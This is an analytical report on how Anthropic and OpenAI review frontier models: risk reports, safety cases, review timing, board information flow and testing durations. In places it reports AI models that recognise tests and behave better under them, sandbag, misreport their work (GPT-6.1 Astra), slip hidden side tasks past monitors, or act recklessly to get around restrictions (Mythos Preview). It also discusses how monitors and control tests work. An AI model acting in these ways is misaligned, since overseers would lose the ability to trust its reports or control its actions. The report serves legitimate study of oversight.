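| Update on reports that staff may have broken the policy | Every quarter | The Board |
| Outside check on whether Anthropic followed its main procedures | About once a year | Not specified |

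An Anthropic Risk Report covers every model that is publicly available on a "coverage date", which can be up to 30 days before publication. It also covers some internal models, including at least those the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each release.

In the worst case, the public might not read about a model until almost seven months after staff start using it. This could happen if one report has a coverage date of 1 January and comes out on 31 January, staff start using the model on 2 January, and the next report comes out on 31 July. The 30-day rule shortens this gap for the most worrying internal models, but the 30 days start when Anthropic determines that a model poses significantly greater risks. Anthropic sets no deadline for that determination, so a slow one would delay the analysis without breaking the rule.

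Anthropic's first Risk Report dates from February 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) links to another whose file name is dated August 2026. If none came out in between, the gap was about six months, the longest the policy allows.

In each report, Anthropic must also discuss any internal deployments since the last one that no report would otherwise have covered. It must explain how it made those deployment decisions and consider whether they still look reasonable given new information. This is useful because it makes the company revisit a decision after people have seen how the model behaves, though Anthropic is still assessing its own decisions.

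The quarterly updates to the Board cover only staff reports of possible breaches of the policy. Anthropic includes reports that turned out to be unfounded, so directors can see how many concerns staff raise and how many the company accepts. If a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, Anthropic promises to tell the Board promptly instead of waiting for the end of the quarter.

In the yearly outside check, reviewers assess whether Anthropic followed its procedures but do not judge the results. They could find that every Risk Report came out on time and went to the right people, even if a report's main conclusion was wrong.

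A deadline can ensure that a report appears but not that it is candid. The blogger behind thezvi finds the companies' risk reports valuable, and sometimes embarrassing for the companies, but doubts that a law could define a report that a determined company would find hard to game. The blogger also supports independent audits, but asks who would do them and who would decide whether a report was good enough.

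OpenAI also has a review schedule, though a less extensive one. Under EU rules, it has committed to checking at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It has also committed to reviewing its 2025 framework at least once a year. Both commitments only require OpenAI to consider changes, so it could meet them without making any.

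### The 14-day wait before capabilities research

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to make later models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better systems that then do the same. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report, reports that Amodei thinks even a limited delay is enough to stop a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and said that Anthropic might extend its own.

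When Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, reviewers have two weeks to look for problems before staff can use it for capabilities work. Staff may still use it for work on alignment, security and safety during that time. As reported, the rule does not require reviewers to reach any finding before the two weeks end. If they find no problems, capabilities work starts on day 15, even if the search was not thorough.

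A 60-day wait could restrict capabilities researchers far more than a 14-day wait. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and its next models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 48 days later, on 9 November. If new frontier models finished training at that pace, a 14-day wait would leave capabilities researchers without the newest model about 29% of the time. With a 60-day wait, they would always be at least one generation behind, because each model would still be off limits when its successor arrived. This is only an illustration, because release dates are a poor guide to when training ends.

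The main objection is that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it keeps the rule. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator who works with coding agents every day points out that Anthropic itself decides what counts as capabilities work and what counts as safety work. The commentator adds that Amodei's essay does not commit anyone to checking that the 14 days are observed, recording which jobs used the new model or publishing the record.

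The two kinds of work are hard to separate in practice. If staff use a new model on day three to speed up the software that runs their experiments, both the safety team and the team training the next model get their results sooner. Anthropic could reasonably call this safety work, and an outsider could reasonably call it a breach.

Tech Trenches similarly complains that no outsider saw the original start date for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, of Anthropic's next model, which the company says it delayed from November to January. The commentator accepts that Anthropic moved something, because its October prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The 14-day rule lacks that support because the company announced it after listing its shares.

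In October, Anthropic agreed to have METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices. An assessor with enough access could partly verify that Anthropic follows the rule by checking when training ended, seeing which jobs used the model in the following two weeks, and reviewing a sample of the jobs that staff had exempted. Until Anthropic gives someone that task, others have to trust that it complies.

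In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) hopes to formalise Anthropic's voluntary steps over time. According to Diario TI, he also describes them as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could shorten or drop the wait without breaking a promise.

### What reopens an approval

A safety concern raised before release keeps a model from the public, but a released model stays available while people investigate, unless someone decides to restrict it. A company therefore needs to specify in advance what will trigger another review.

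At OpenAI, a major change in how people can use a model, an unexpected gain in capability, and reasonable evidence that safeguards are not working each trigger a review. In the last case, OpenAI promises to check the information and then review whether the safeguards are still sufficient. For example, if a researcher reports a prompt that makes a released model answer dangerous questions, staff would first confirm that the prompt works, then judge whether other protections, such as monitoring, still keep the risk low enough. OpenAI sets no deadline for either step and does not commit to restricting the model in the meantime.

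OpenAI also watches for better ways of using a model, since these can undermine an old approval, and reassesses its tests as needed. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, risk assessment may continue after release and draw on monitoring and investigations of serious incidents. According to Blockport, OpenAI must also revise a model's report if further training changes the model's capabilities or new connections to other software increase the risk.

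A rival's release can also prompt OpenAI to reconsider its safeguards. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The reasoning is that strict rules at one company achieve less when people can get the same help from another company's model. The danger is that each company may use another's weaker safeguards as a reason to weaken its own.

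OpenAI has revisited its own judgements at least twice in 2026. In July it paused internal access to its long-running model. By 1 September, after further tests, it had changed Astra's cybersecurity rating from possible Critical to definite Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this rating means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

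Both reversals came before a public release, when few people depended on the models. Withdrawing a product that thousands of companies have built into their work would cost much more and be harder to keep quiet, so these cases are weak evidence of how readily OpenAI would do it.

### How often the reviewers meet

OpenAI's 2025 framework and Anthropic's July 2026 policy do not state how often any of their review or oversight bodies meet. OpenAI describes the Safety Advisory Group's duties but gives no meeting schedule for it or for the Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic promises to brief the Long-Term Benefit Trust "regularly" but does not define the word.

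Companies are more specific about tests than about review meetings. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of evaluations among the elements these policies tend to share, with tests during training and before and after deployment. But a company can keep a promise to test every model before release without deciding whether reviewers will discuss the results in a two-hour meeting or a few emails.

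The two documents do allow a rough count of how often each body has something to deal with.

| Body | What puts work in front of it | Minimum implied |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Covered deployments, urgent reports, changes to the framework | One review for each covered deployment |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Its own requests and whatever the company brings to it | None |
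| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk Reports and relevant decisions about models | Two to four reports a year |
| Anthropic's Board | Risk Reports, updates on possible breaches, changes to the policy | Two to four reports and four updates a year |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Risk Reports and briefings | Two to four reports a year |

These are minimums for how often items reach reviewers, and they don't translate directly into meetings, because a board can deal with several items in one sitting or approve a document in writing without meeting. Anthropic's Board and Trust usually just receive a Risk Report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, but both bodies must approve it themselves if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other companies'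 models already create.

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and the Board had to approve each one. Directors therefore handled safety rules more often than once a quarter. Some of the changes were minor, though, and the number of approvals does not show how long directors spent on them.

Five events at OpenAI fell within eight weeks in August and September 2026: the first assessment of Astra, its designation as Critical, its release, the September internet incident and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. If the Safety Advisory Group considered all five, it had a major question to settle about every ten days. A group that met quarterly could not have kept up, so it probably met far more often or left some of these decisions to others. OpenAI's public statements do not make clear which.

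Anthropic may eventually publish how many times its board meets each year. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and companies listed in the United States ordinarily have to disclose this number. It would include meetings about any board business, such as executive pay or acquisitions, but not meetings of the Trust, which is a separate body.

Three dates for each model would be more useful for judging a review body than an exact count of its meetings: when the model was ready to test, when reviewers first saw results, and when they gave their advice. A count would not show whether reviewers saw the evidence in time, because a committee could meet 20 times in a year and still first hear about a model the day before its launch.

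## What information reaches the reviewers

Reviewers seldom test a model themselves. They rely on testers and engineers to find problems and report them in writing. At OpenAI, reviewers mainly read two reports on each model. Anthropic's executives get a longer report covering all the company's models. OpenAI has also started to require safety cases for some research work.

| Document | Who writes it | What it must contain | What its readers can decide |
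|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Capabilities Report | OpenAI staff, with no team specified | Results of the automated tests and anything that affects how to read them | The model has crossed a danger threshold, has not crossed it, or needs deeper study |
| OpenAI's Safeguards Report | OpenAI staff, with no team specified | Routes to severe harm, the protection against each, evidence that it works, the remaining risk, and gaps in the information | Recommend release, ask for more testing, or propose other conditions |
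| Anthropic's Risk Report | Anthropic's own subject experts | Threat models, test evidence, protections, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify it | Whether the assessment is adequate, and whether development and deployment plans go ahead |
| Safety case for research at OpenAI | OpenAI staff | An argument, with evidence, that the work is safe enough under stated conditions | Whether the work may run |

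### OpenAI's two reports

Anthropic introduced a similar pair of reports in October 2024, and OpenAI acknowledged the parallel when it adopted its own six months later.

A Capabilities Report has to include the scores and any observations that should change how reviewers interpret them. For example, if a software fault ended a third of the test runs early, the score would be too low, but reviewers could allow for this only if the testers reported it. The testers decide what to report, and few people outside their team would notice an omission.

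Staff must support each claim they make in a Safeguards Report. Claims about protection from malicious users can rest on refusals, monitoring or restricted access. To address the risk of misalignment, staff can argue that the model cannot carry out harmful tasks alone, that it has good values, that it reliably follows instructions, that overseers would catch it, or that its environment gives it no way to do harm.

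Each claim needs its own evidence. To support a claim about monitoring, staff can act as a rogue agent and count how often the monitor catches them. To support a claim about the environment, they can run a "canary evaluation", in which the model tries to get past a deliberately weakened copy of the security controls. A model that fails is unlikely to get past the real controls.

OpenAI asks for at least one such claim for every plausible known route to severe harm. The report will therefore omit any route that nobody has thought of, and one claim can be enough even if there is no backup should it fail. However, the report must list notable limitations in its information. That list is probably the best place for a reviewer to start, because OpenAI has to disclose there what it did not test.

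### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's own subject experts assess the risks and draft each Risk Report. They must explain how they chose which dangers to assess, set out the evidence on each model, and describe the protections and how well they work. They also estimate the risk that remains for each danger and overall, and explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's work justify that risk. OpenAI does not require a case for the benefits in either of its reports.

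Anthropic must provide extra information if it thinks the risk from AI across the industry is high and argues for going ahead partly because rivals' models pose similar dangers anyway. It must compare its models and protections with its competitors' and describe what it has done to alert the public and press for regulation. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from models other companies have already released.

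Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) runs to about 100 pages and concentrates on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Its main sections each cover one danger: sabotage by AI models inside organisations that rely on them, automated research, known chemical and biological weapons, and new ones. Anthropic rated the risk low or very low in each case, with substantial uncertainty about new weapons.

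The argument about sabotage has four parts. Experience with earlier models gave little reason to expect a model with dangerous goals of its own. Tests of Opus 4.6 found no such goals. The model was not capable enough at deception to have undermined those tests. It also had limited ability to reason out of sight or complete long software projects.

The third part supports the second, because the test results are weak evidence if the model could have fooled the testers. Anthropic presented that part as a separate claim with its own evidence, including work on whether the model recognises tests and whether its written reasoning reflects what it is doing. A reviewer who doubts the conclusion can therefore see which evidence to challenge. Outside readers get less information, because Anthropic removed one appendix, including its title, from the public version.

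### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties each safety case to a specific context of use. A sound case for letting 50 engineers use a model without internet access would not support releasing the same model to the public.

In September 2026 OpenAI argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its early guidelines for these documents cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

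Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that by November OpenAI required every research job in which models act as agents to have a link to an approved safety case. The Control Room gives each job an identification number, and the system checks that number whenever the job requests output from a model to see whether the job may continue. If the Control Room fails, every request fails too.

This makes it much harder for a researcher to skip the paperwork, which is an improvement on a report that might go unread. But OpenAI had described full safety cases as an aspiration only six weeks earlier, so the approved cases are probably much less thorough than those in aviation. Researchers will presumably also reuse a case for many jobs. The approver then has to check whether the old argument still fits the new work, and it is easy to skip a careful check when the previous 20 jobs caused no trouble.

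### How information gets lost

A low score may mean that the model lacks a capability or that the testers did not try hard enough to elicit it, and the score alone does not show which. OpenAI's testers may train a model further if the company plans to publish its weights, since attackers could then do the same. Reviewers can judge the testers' effort by asking how many attempts they allowed, which tools the model had, and how long a skilled person spent trying to improve the result.

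Even careful testing can understate how often a model misbehaves if the model recognises tests. Suppose a model exceeds its instructions in 2% of ordinary tasks, but recognises 80% of test tasks as tests and behaves perfectly in those. In a run of 500 test tasks, only 100 would show its ordinary behaviour. Testers should expect about two failures, a measured rate of 0.4% instead of the true 2%. There would also be a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of seeing no failures at all, compared with about 1 in 24,000 if the model had recognised none of the tests.

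Running 5,000 more tests of the same kind would only make the testers more confident in the wrong figure. More realistic tests and records of the model's behaviour in real use would help.

Models may also "sandbag", or do worse on a safety test than they would under real conditions. OpenAI plans to respond by finding a way of testing that overcomes this, or by assuming a cautious upper limit for what the model can do. For example, if a model completed 30% of tasks that looked like tests and 55% of similar tasks that looked like ordinary work, reviewers should plan for at least 55%.

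AI models also increasingly help produce the evidence. Anthropic expects that, once models can automate AI research, they may do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and may be able to manipulate it. It recommends very high standards of evidence at that point. The concern seems reasonable well before then, because GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misreported what it had done in OpenAI's tests. Staff who asked a model like that to summarise its own test records would need to check the summary against the records.

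Summaries lose information even when everyone involved is honest. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of an agent. If one model scored 60% at every stage, and another scored 90% on the laboratory stage where beginners usually fail and 52.5% on the other four, both would average 60%. Reviewers who saw only the average would treat the two models alike, though the second might give a beginner much more help.

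In its February summary, Anthropic rated the risks from both sabotage and known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible". The first rating rests on arguments about one model's goals and limits, and the second largely on filters, monitoring and access controls. A director who read only the summary would not learn that different events could invalidate each rating.

Authors' positions within a company can affect what they write. In 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations. According to aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, the safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety, who reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. In his memo about the change, Chen acknowledged that the company was training models much faster and that release cycles had become much shorter.

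The people who write up a model's dangers therefore answer, two steps up, to the executive responsible for building it. This can matter even if they hide nothing. An author who might investigate an odd result with a month to spare may instead describe it as something to watch if the launch is ten days away.

The merger could also improve the flow of information. The Next Web quotes a promise of a "more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions", and safety staff who work alongside researchers should hear about problems earlier. But OpenAI has repeatedly closed safety teams. It closed its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, in May 2024, its AGI Readiness team that October, and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months. Each closure scatters people who know which old tests were unreliable and why, and the reports probably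 contain little of that knowledge.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of reviewers discounting a correct warning. The rollout finished on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI later accepted that this sycophancy raised safety concerns, including for users' mental health.

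The company explained what had gone wrong in a post-mortem the following week, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Staff had combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and an additional training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they seem to have weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

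Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy.

The numerical evidence favoured releasing the update. Automated tests generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in a small trial that compared it with the old one. OpenAI released the update even though a few testers had a bad feeling about it, and later called this the wrong decision.

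The testers' unease reached the people who decided on the launch, so better reporting alone would not have prevented the mistake. The problem was that the company weighed this unease against a trial that measured whether users liked the model. People tend to enjoy agreement, so a more flattering model could be expected to do well in such a trial, and a larger trial would probably have made the company more confident. The testers' impressions were vague, but the model's flattery distorted them less than it distorted the other available evidence.

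OpenAI found the problem after release by monitoring early use and feedback for two days. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Staff changed the model's standing instructions late that night to limit the damage. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics look good. It added tests for sycophancy to its release process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an optional early phase in which some users could try a model and comment before launch. It also promised to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this update properly because it expected the change to be small.

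The company had published its current Preparedness Framework only ten days before the rollout. The framework would have been little help, because it focuses on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and a flattering chatbot does not meet its definition of severe harm. An advisory group could have received complete and accurate reports on all three dangers without learning about the chatbot's flattery.

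OpenAI seems to have used the same kind of evidence better in September 2026, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The reasons were again behavioural, and customers would have liked the model's persistence. But internal tests had already found the overreach and the inaccurate accounts, so reviewers had more to go on than a tester's impression. It is much less certain that OpenAI would now hold back a launch on an impression alone.

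### The directors who were not told

OpenAI's directors had complained about missing information well before then. Helen Toner, who served on the board until November 2023, said in a 2024 podcast interview that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from Twitter. She also said that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

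In 2025, the journalist Keach Hagey described two cases in the Wall Street Journal involving a joint OpenAI and Microsoft safety board that was supposed to approve releases. According to Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that it had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft began testing GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. OpenAI's independent directors learned of the test from an employee in a hallway, after a six-hour meeting in which nobody had mentioned it.

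When the board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, a law firm's review concluded that the board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Altman's critics supplied much of the public account, so it is open to dispute, but the two cases Hagey describes concern records, which are easier to check than opinions about someone's honesty.

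In both cases the directors depended on the chief executive to tell them what a safety body had decided. They discovered the gaps in what they knew through a request for documents in one case and a chance conversation in the other. A board can get this information routinely if the review body sends its recommendation to the directors and the chief executive at the same time. OpenAI now documents its advisory group's recommendations and lets the Safety and Security Committee demand reports, but the committee still has to know what to ask for.

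### Written criticism and second opinions

Anthropic asks staff to criticise each draft Risk Report before anyone approves it, looking in particular for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. It usually asks trusted outsiders as well. The drafters may use the comments to improve the report, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must receive the internal feedback along with it. After they approve the report, they must send both the report and that feedback to the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

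This is the most useful safeguard against lost information, because authors cannot hide an objection by leaving it out of their final text. But Anthropic does not require the authors to answer each criticism, and the directors and trustees normally see the comments only after the decision. The policy requires executives to share internal feedback with both bodies and does not mention outsiders' comments.

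OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can consult independent experts, who may see gaps that its members miss. A virologist, for instance, might notice that a set of laboratory questions omits the step at which most real attempts fail. But because consulting them is optional, reviewers are most likely to seek a second opinion when they already have doubts, and a misleading report that looks convincing may never get one.

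Anthropic must also give at least 200 employees the unredacted Risk Report, and all staff with ordinary clearance a version with minimal redactions. Until July 2026, everyone in that larger group received the unredacted report. Anthropic restricted access because the company was growing and some information was both important to the risk assessment and highly sensitive.

Those 200 people can compare the full report with the public one and object if the redactions hide something important. Their objections could matter because Anthropic must get an outside review when a report on its most capable class of models leaves out too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Anthropic does not explain how it chooses the 200. A group drawn mostly from the teams that wrote the report would be a much weaker check than one that included, for example, security engineers and people who had criticised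 the previous report.

### Reporting a concern

Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose among recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a member of the Board. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document what it finds, and protect people who report from retaliation.

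This process works best for clear breaches, such as a missed report or a skipped approval. A tester who thinks a Risk Report followed every rule but still reached a complacent conclusion has no breach to report, and would have to raise the concern during the feedback stage, before the executives approve the report.

In its framework, OpenAI refers staff with concerns to a separate company policy and promises to track and investigate suspected breaches. The board that took over after Altman's return also announced an anonymous hotline in March 2024. These channels matter more than their brief treatment in the framework suggests, because the directors once learned from an employee in a hallway something they had not been told in a formal meeting.

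Staff can also raise concerns publicly. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which bar people from criticising an employer, in ways that would stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. OpenAI released most former employees from such agreements in 2024, after press reports that those who refused to sign risked losing their shares.

thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for Apollo Research, one of the organisations now assessing OpenAI. Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that and explain how it limits the findings. The restriction protects OpenAI from the publication of employees' mistaken remarks, but a true remark with no written record may never become public.

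### David Robinson's departure

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its major launches. In three and a half years at the company, he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the reports for 12 frontier launches. He left in autumn 2026 and explained why that October in an essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* quotes the employee's central complaint, that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks is needed. He objected in particular to "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. The GPT-4o update is a fair example. OpenAI noticed the fault quickly and fixed it within days, but the public had already been using the model.

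Robinson wanted AI companies to draw on the safety expertise of other fields. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports his comparison with nuclear power and aviation, where engineers build in enough redundancy that one failure should not cause a disaster. He argued that AI companies build in far less redundancy, although irreversibly losing control of AI would do much more harm than a single meltdown. In OpenAI's Safeguards Reports, for example, a single well-supported claim can be enough to address a given route to harm.

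Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* recounts that he also called for new science to show that more capable models will make safe choices when nobody is watching. Reviewers need this too. If nobody can tell how a model behaves unobserved, even careful, candid reports can only give reviewers an accurate account of how it behaves in tests.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. The company had some evidence that it does slow down, having paused training in August and dropped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September.

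The reply did not really address Robinson's point about pace. A company can stop when it sees a serious problem but still move too fast to notice most of them. We can't tell from his essay whether this is true of OpenAI, because one person's account of a culture is hard to check. In the passages that these outlets quote, he does not accuse anyone of hiding results from the reviewers. ITPro reports that California makes a similar allegation in its lawsuit, that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A court may eventually test that claim against internal documents.

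Robinson's reasons for leaving are directly relevant to the reporting channels. According to Tom's Hardware, he thought he should have stayed and fought for fundamental change, but that the company's pace of work made this next to impossible. He decided he could do more from outside, although he had helped write the rules and worked on a dozen launches, and so presumably knew how to raise a concern internally.

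## How review time is divided between releases

David Robinson complained that OpenAI moved from one launch to the next too fast to take proper care. How much care a model gets depends on the time before its launch and on how many other models its reviewers have to consider. Companies ration reviewers' time, mostly by testing every new model quickly and studying only a few in depth.

### Quick tests for every model, expert studies for a few

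OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group gets automated test results for every model that the 2025 framework covers. If the results leave doubt, the group can ask for a slower expert study, which OpenAI calls a "deep dive". The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the automated tests as cheap and the deep dives as rigorous but less frequent.

OpenAI wants its tests to have high recall, meaning they flag most of the models that have crossed a danger threshold, and high precision, meaning most of the models they flag have crossed one. Suppose a company produces 40 new models and updates in a year, and 2 of them have crossed a threshold. If the automated tests flag 90% of the dangerous models and mistakenly flag 10% of the rest, they will flag between five and six on average. At three weeks per deep dive, the experts would have about 17 weeks of work, compared with 120 if they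 reviewed every model. The company would miss a dangerous model about once every five years.

That looks like a good tradeoff, but nobody can measure the 90% without running deep dives on models that passed the automated tests. OpenAI would learn the most about this from its periodic deep dives if it picked some of the models at random instead of only the ones that looked worrying.

Automated tests also become less useful as models improve. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report it published with the model in April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that the model scored close to the maximum on many of the company's most concrete tests. A test that every new model passes easily no longer shows which models need expert study. Anthropic relied instead on performance trends, which it called noisy, and on staff impressions of the model, which it called subjective. Both require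 more judgement from reviewers than a test score does.

Companies also save time by taking precautions before they are sure a model needs them. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This means it can skip the argument about capability and spend the time on safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers a flagship model, Sol, and two cheaper ones, Terra and Luna, in a single report. OpenAI treated all three as High in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, and adapted the safeguards to each model. Anthropic similarly goes into less detail on whether a model has crossed a threshold if the model already has the protections that crossing it would require.

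This is a sensible shortcut as long as the safeguards work, but companies also reuse safeguards, which may work less well on a more capable model. Anthropic found that an early version of Mythos Preview was meaningfully better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor flagging them. If an unchanged monitor caught 90% of such attempts by the old model and 70% by the new one, the share getting through would triple, from 10% to 30%. Reviewers who reuse a safeguard therefore need to rerun at least the tests that check it against the new model.

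OpenAI's rules require it to record why it accepts a model's remaining risk and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. If staff write those conditions precisely, the next reviewer could check them one by one instead of starting again.

### Updates that look minor

An update that staff wrongly judge minor may skip even the least demanding tests, because OpenAI promises to run them only on models that the framework covers. The Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases, but someone must first recognise that a case is unclear.

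Review is most likely to miss a significant update when the original model was already close to a threshold. Suppose the warning level is a score of 50% on a set of biology questions, and one model scores 20% and another 47%. An update that adds five points would take the second model past the warning level but make no practical difference to the first. OpenAI's lighter rule for models that it fine-tunes or distils includes no condition on how close the original came to the High threshold. A company could fix this with little extra work by requiring a full set of tests for any update to a model within, say, ten points of a warning level.

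An update can also weaken a safeguard without making the model more capable. Retraining a model to be more helpful may make it refuse less often, which a comparison of capability scores would not detect. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter its users was roughly this kind of failure.

Sometimes a company updates a model after its safety tests and releases the new version untested. In April 2025 Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times that OpenAI had run safety tests on earlier versions of its models and then improved the models before release (article reproduced in Goldbach 2025, *Need Longer AI Testing Time*). A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the tested versions were "basically identical" to the released ones. That may well be true, but only tests on the final version could show it.

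There seems to be no public case of an update that staff judged minor but that crossed a danger threshold. This is only mildly reassuring, since a company that skipped the tests would have no result to publish.

### How long the reviews have taken

Criddle reported that, according to eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, it had become less thorough, and staff and outside groups now had days to test models instead of several months. Some testers got less than a week with o3, a model designed for complex reasoning. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

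OpenAI had faced a similar complaint in July 2024, when The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

A safety concern extended Anthropic's review of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. According to Infobae, relaying a Bloomberg account, members of the safety team warned Amodei shortly before the launch that the model might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, but he told staff to take the time they needed. After almost a week of tests, they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the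 delay painful.

If the tests had confirmed the fear, Anthropic's policy would have required stronger protections or, until those were ready, a deliberately weakened model or a postponed launch. The episode shows that staff at Anthropic could pause a release shortly before launch. But the warning came from people who happened to be worried, and a week was enough partly because the results were reassuring.

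| Model | Reported time | What the time covered | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | Six months | Testing before release | Financial Times |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | About a week | Safety tests before release | Washington Post |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Almost a week | Extra tests after a warning | Bloomberg |
| o3, April 2025 | Less than a week | Access for some testers | Financial Times |
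| Claude Mythos Preview, February 2026 | 24 hours | Alignment review before wide internal use | Anthropic |

The periods in the table measure different things, so they do not show a steady decline from six months to one day. The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview took place before internal use. Before then, Anthropic had held no separate review at that stage, and its staff could use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready.

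During those 24 hours, Anthropic kept the model out of its agentic tools and let only a small group test it. Staff from the alignment, security and interpretability teams (interpretability studies a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They checked whether the model was underperforming on purpose, replayed a week of internal coding requests, and tried to get the model to steal its own weights. They found no sign of consistent dangerous goals. Research leaders then read a single recommendation and approved internal use, which began on 24 February.

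The review missed the most concerning behaviours Anthropic eventually saw in the model, which emerged only when staff used it under monitoring. Anthropic gave several reasons, including that the 24-hour review had encouraged testers to look for the most blatant failures, and that the worst behaviours were rare and tended to appear in very long tasks that its automated tester could not imitate well.

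Monitoring of internal use found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single model outputs) and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002%. To have a 95% chance of seeing one example, testers would need at least 30,000 completions for the first and about 1.5 million for the second, all resembling real work. Testers can produce many completions in a day, but making them realistic is much harder.

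Anthropic still thought the check worthwhile and plans to repeat it, rehearsing on earlier versions of the model. That seems right, because the check took one day and could have caught a crude failure before the model reached internal systems. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic says nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions of the model, and describes the final version as greatly improved but not free of reckless behaviour.

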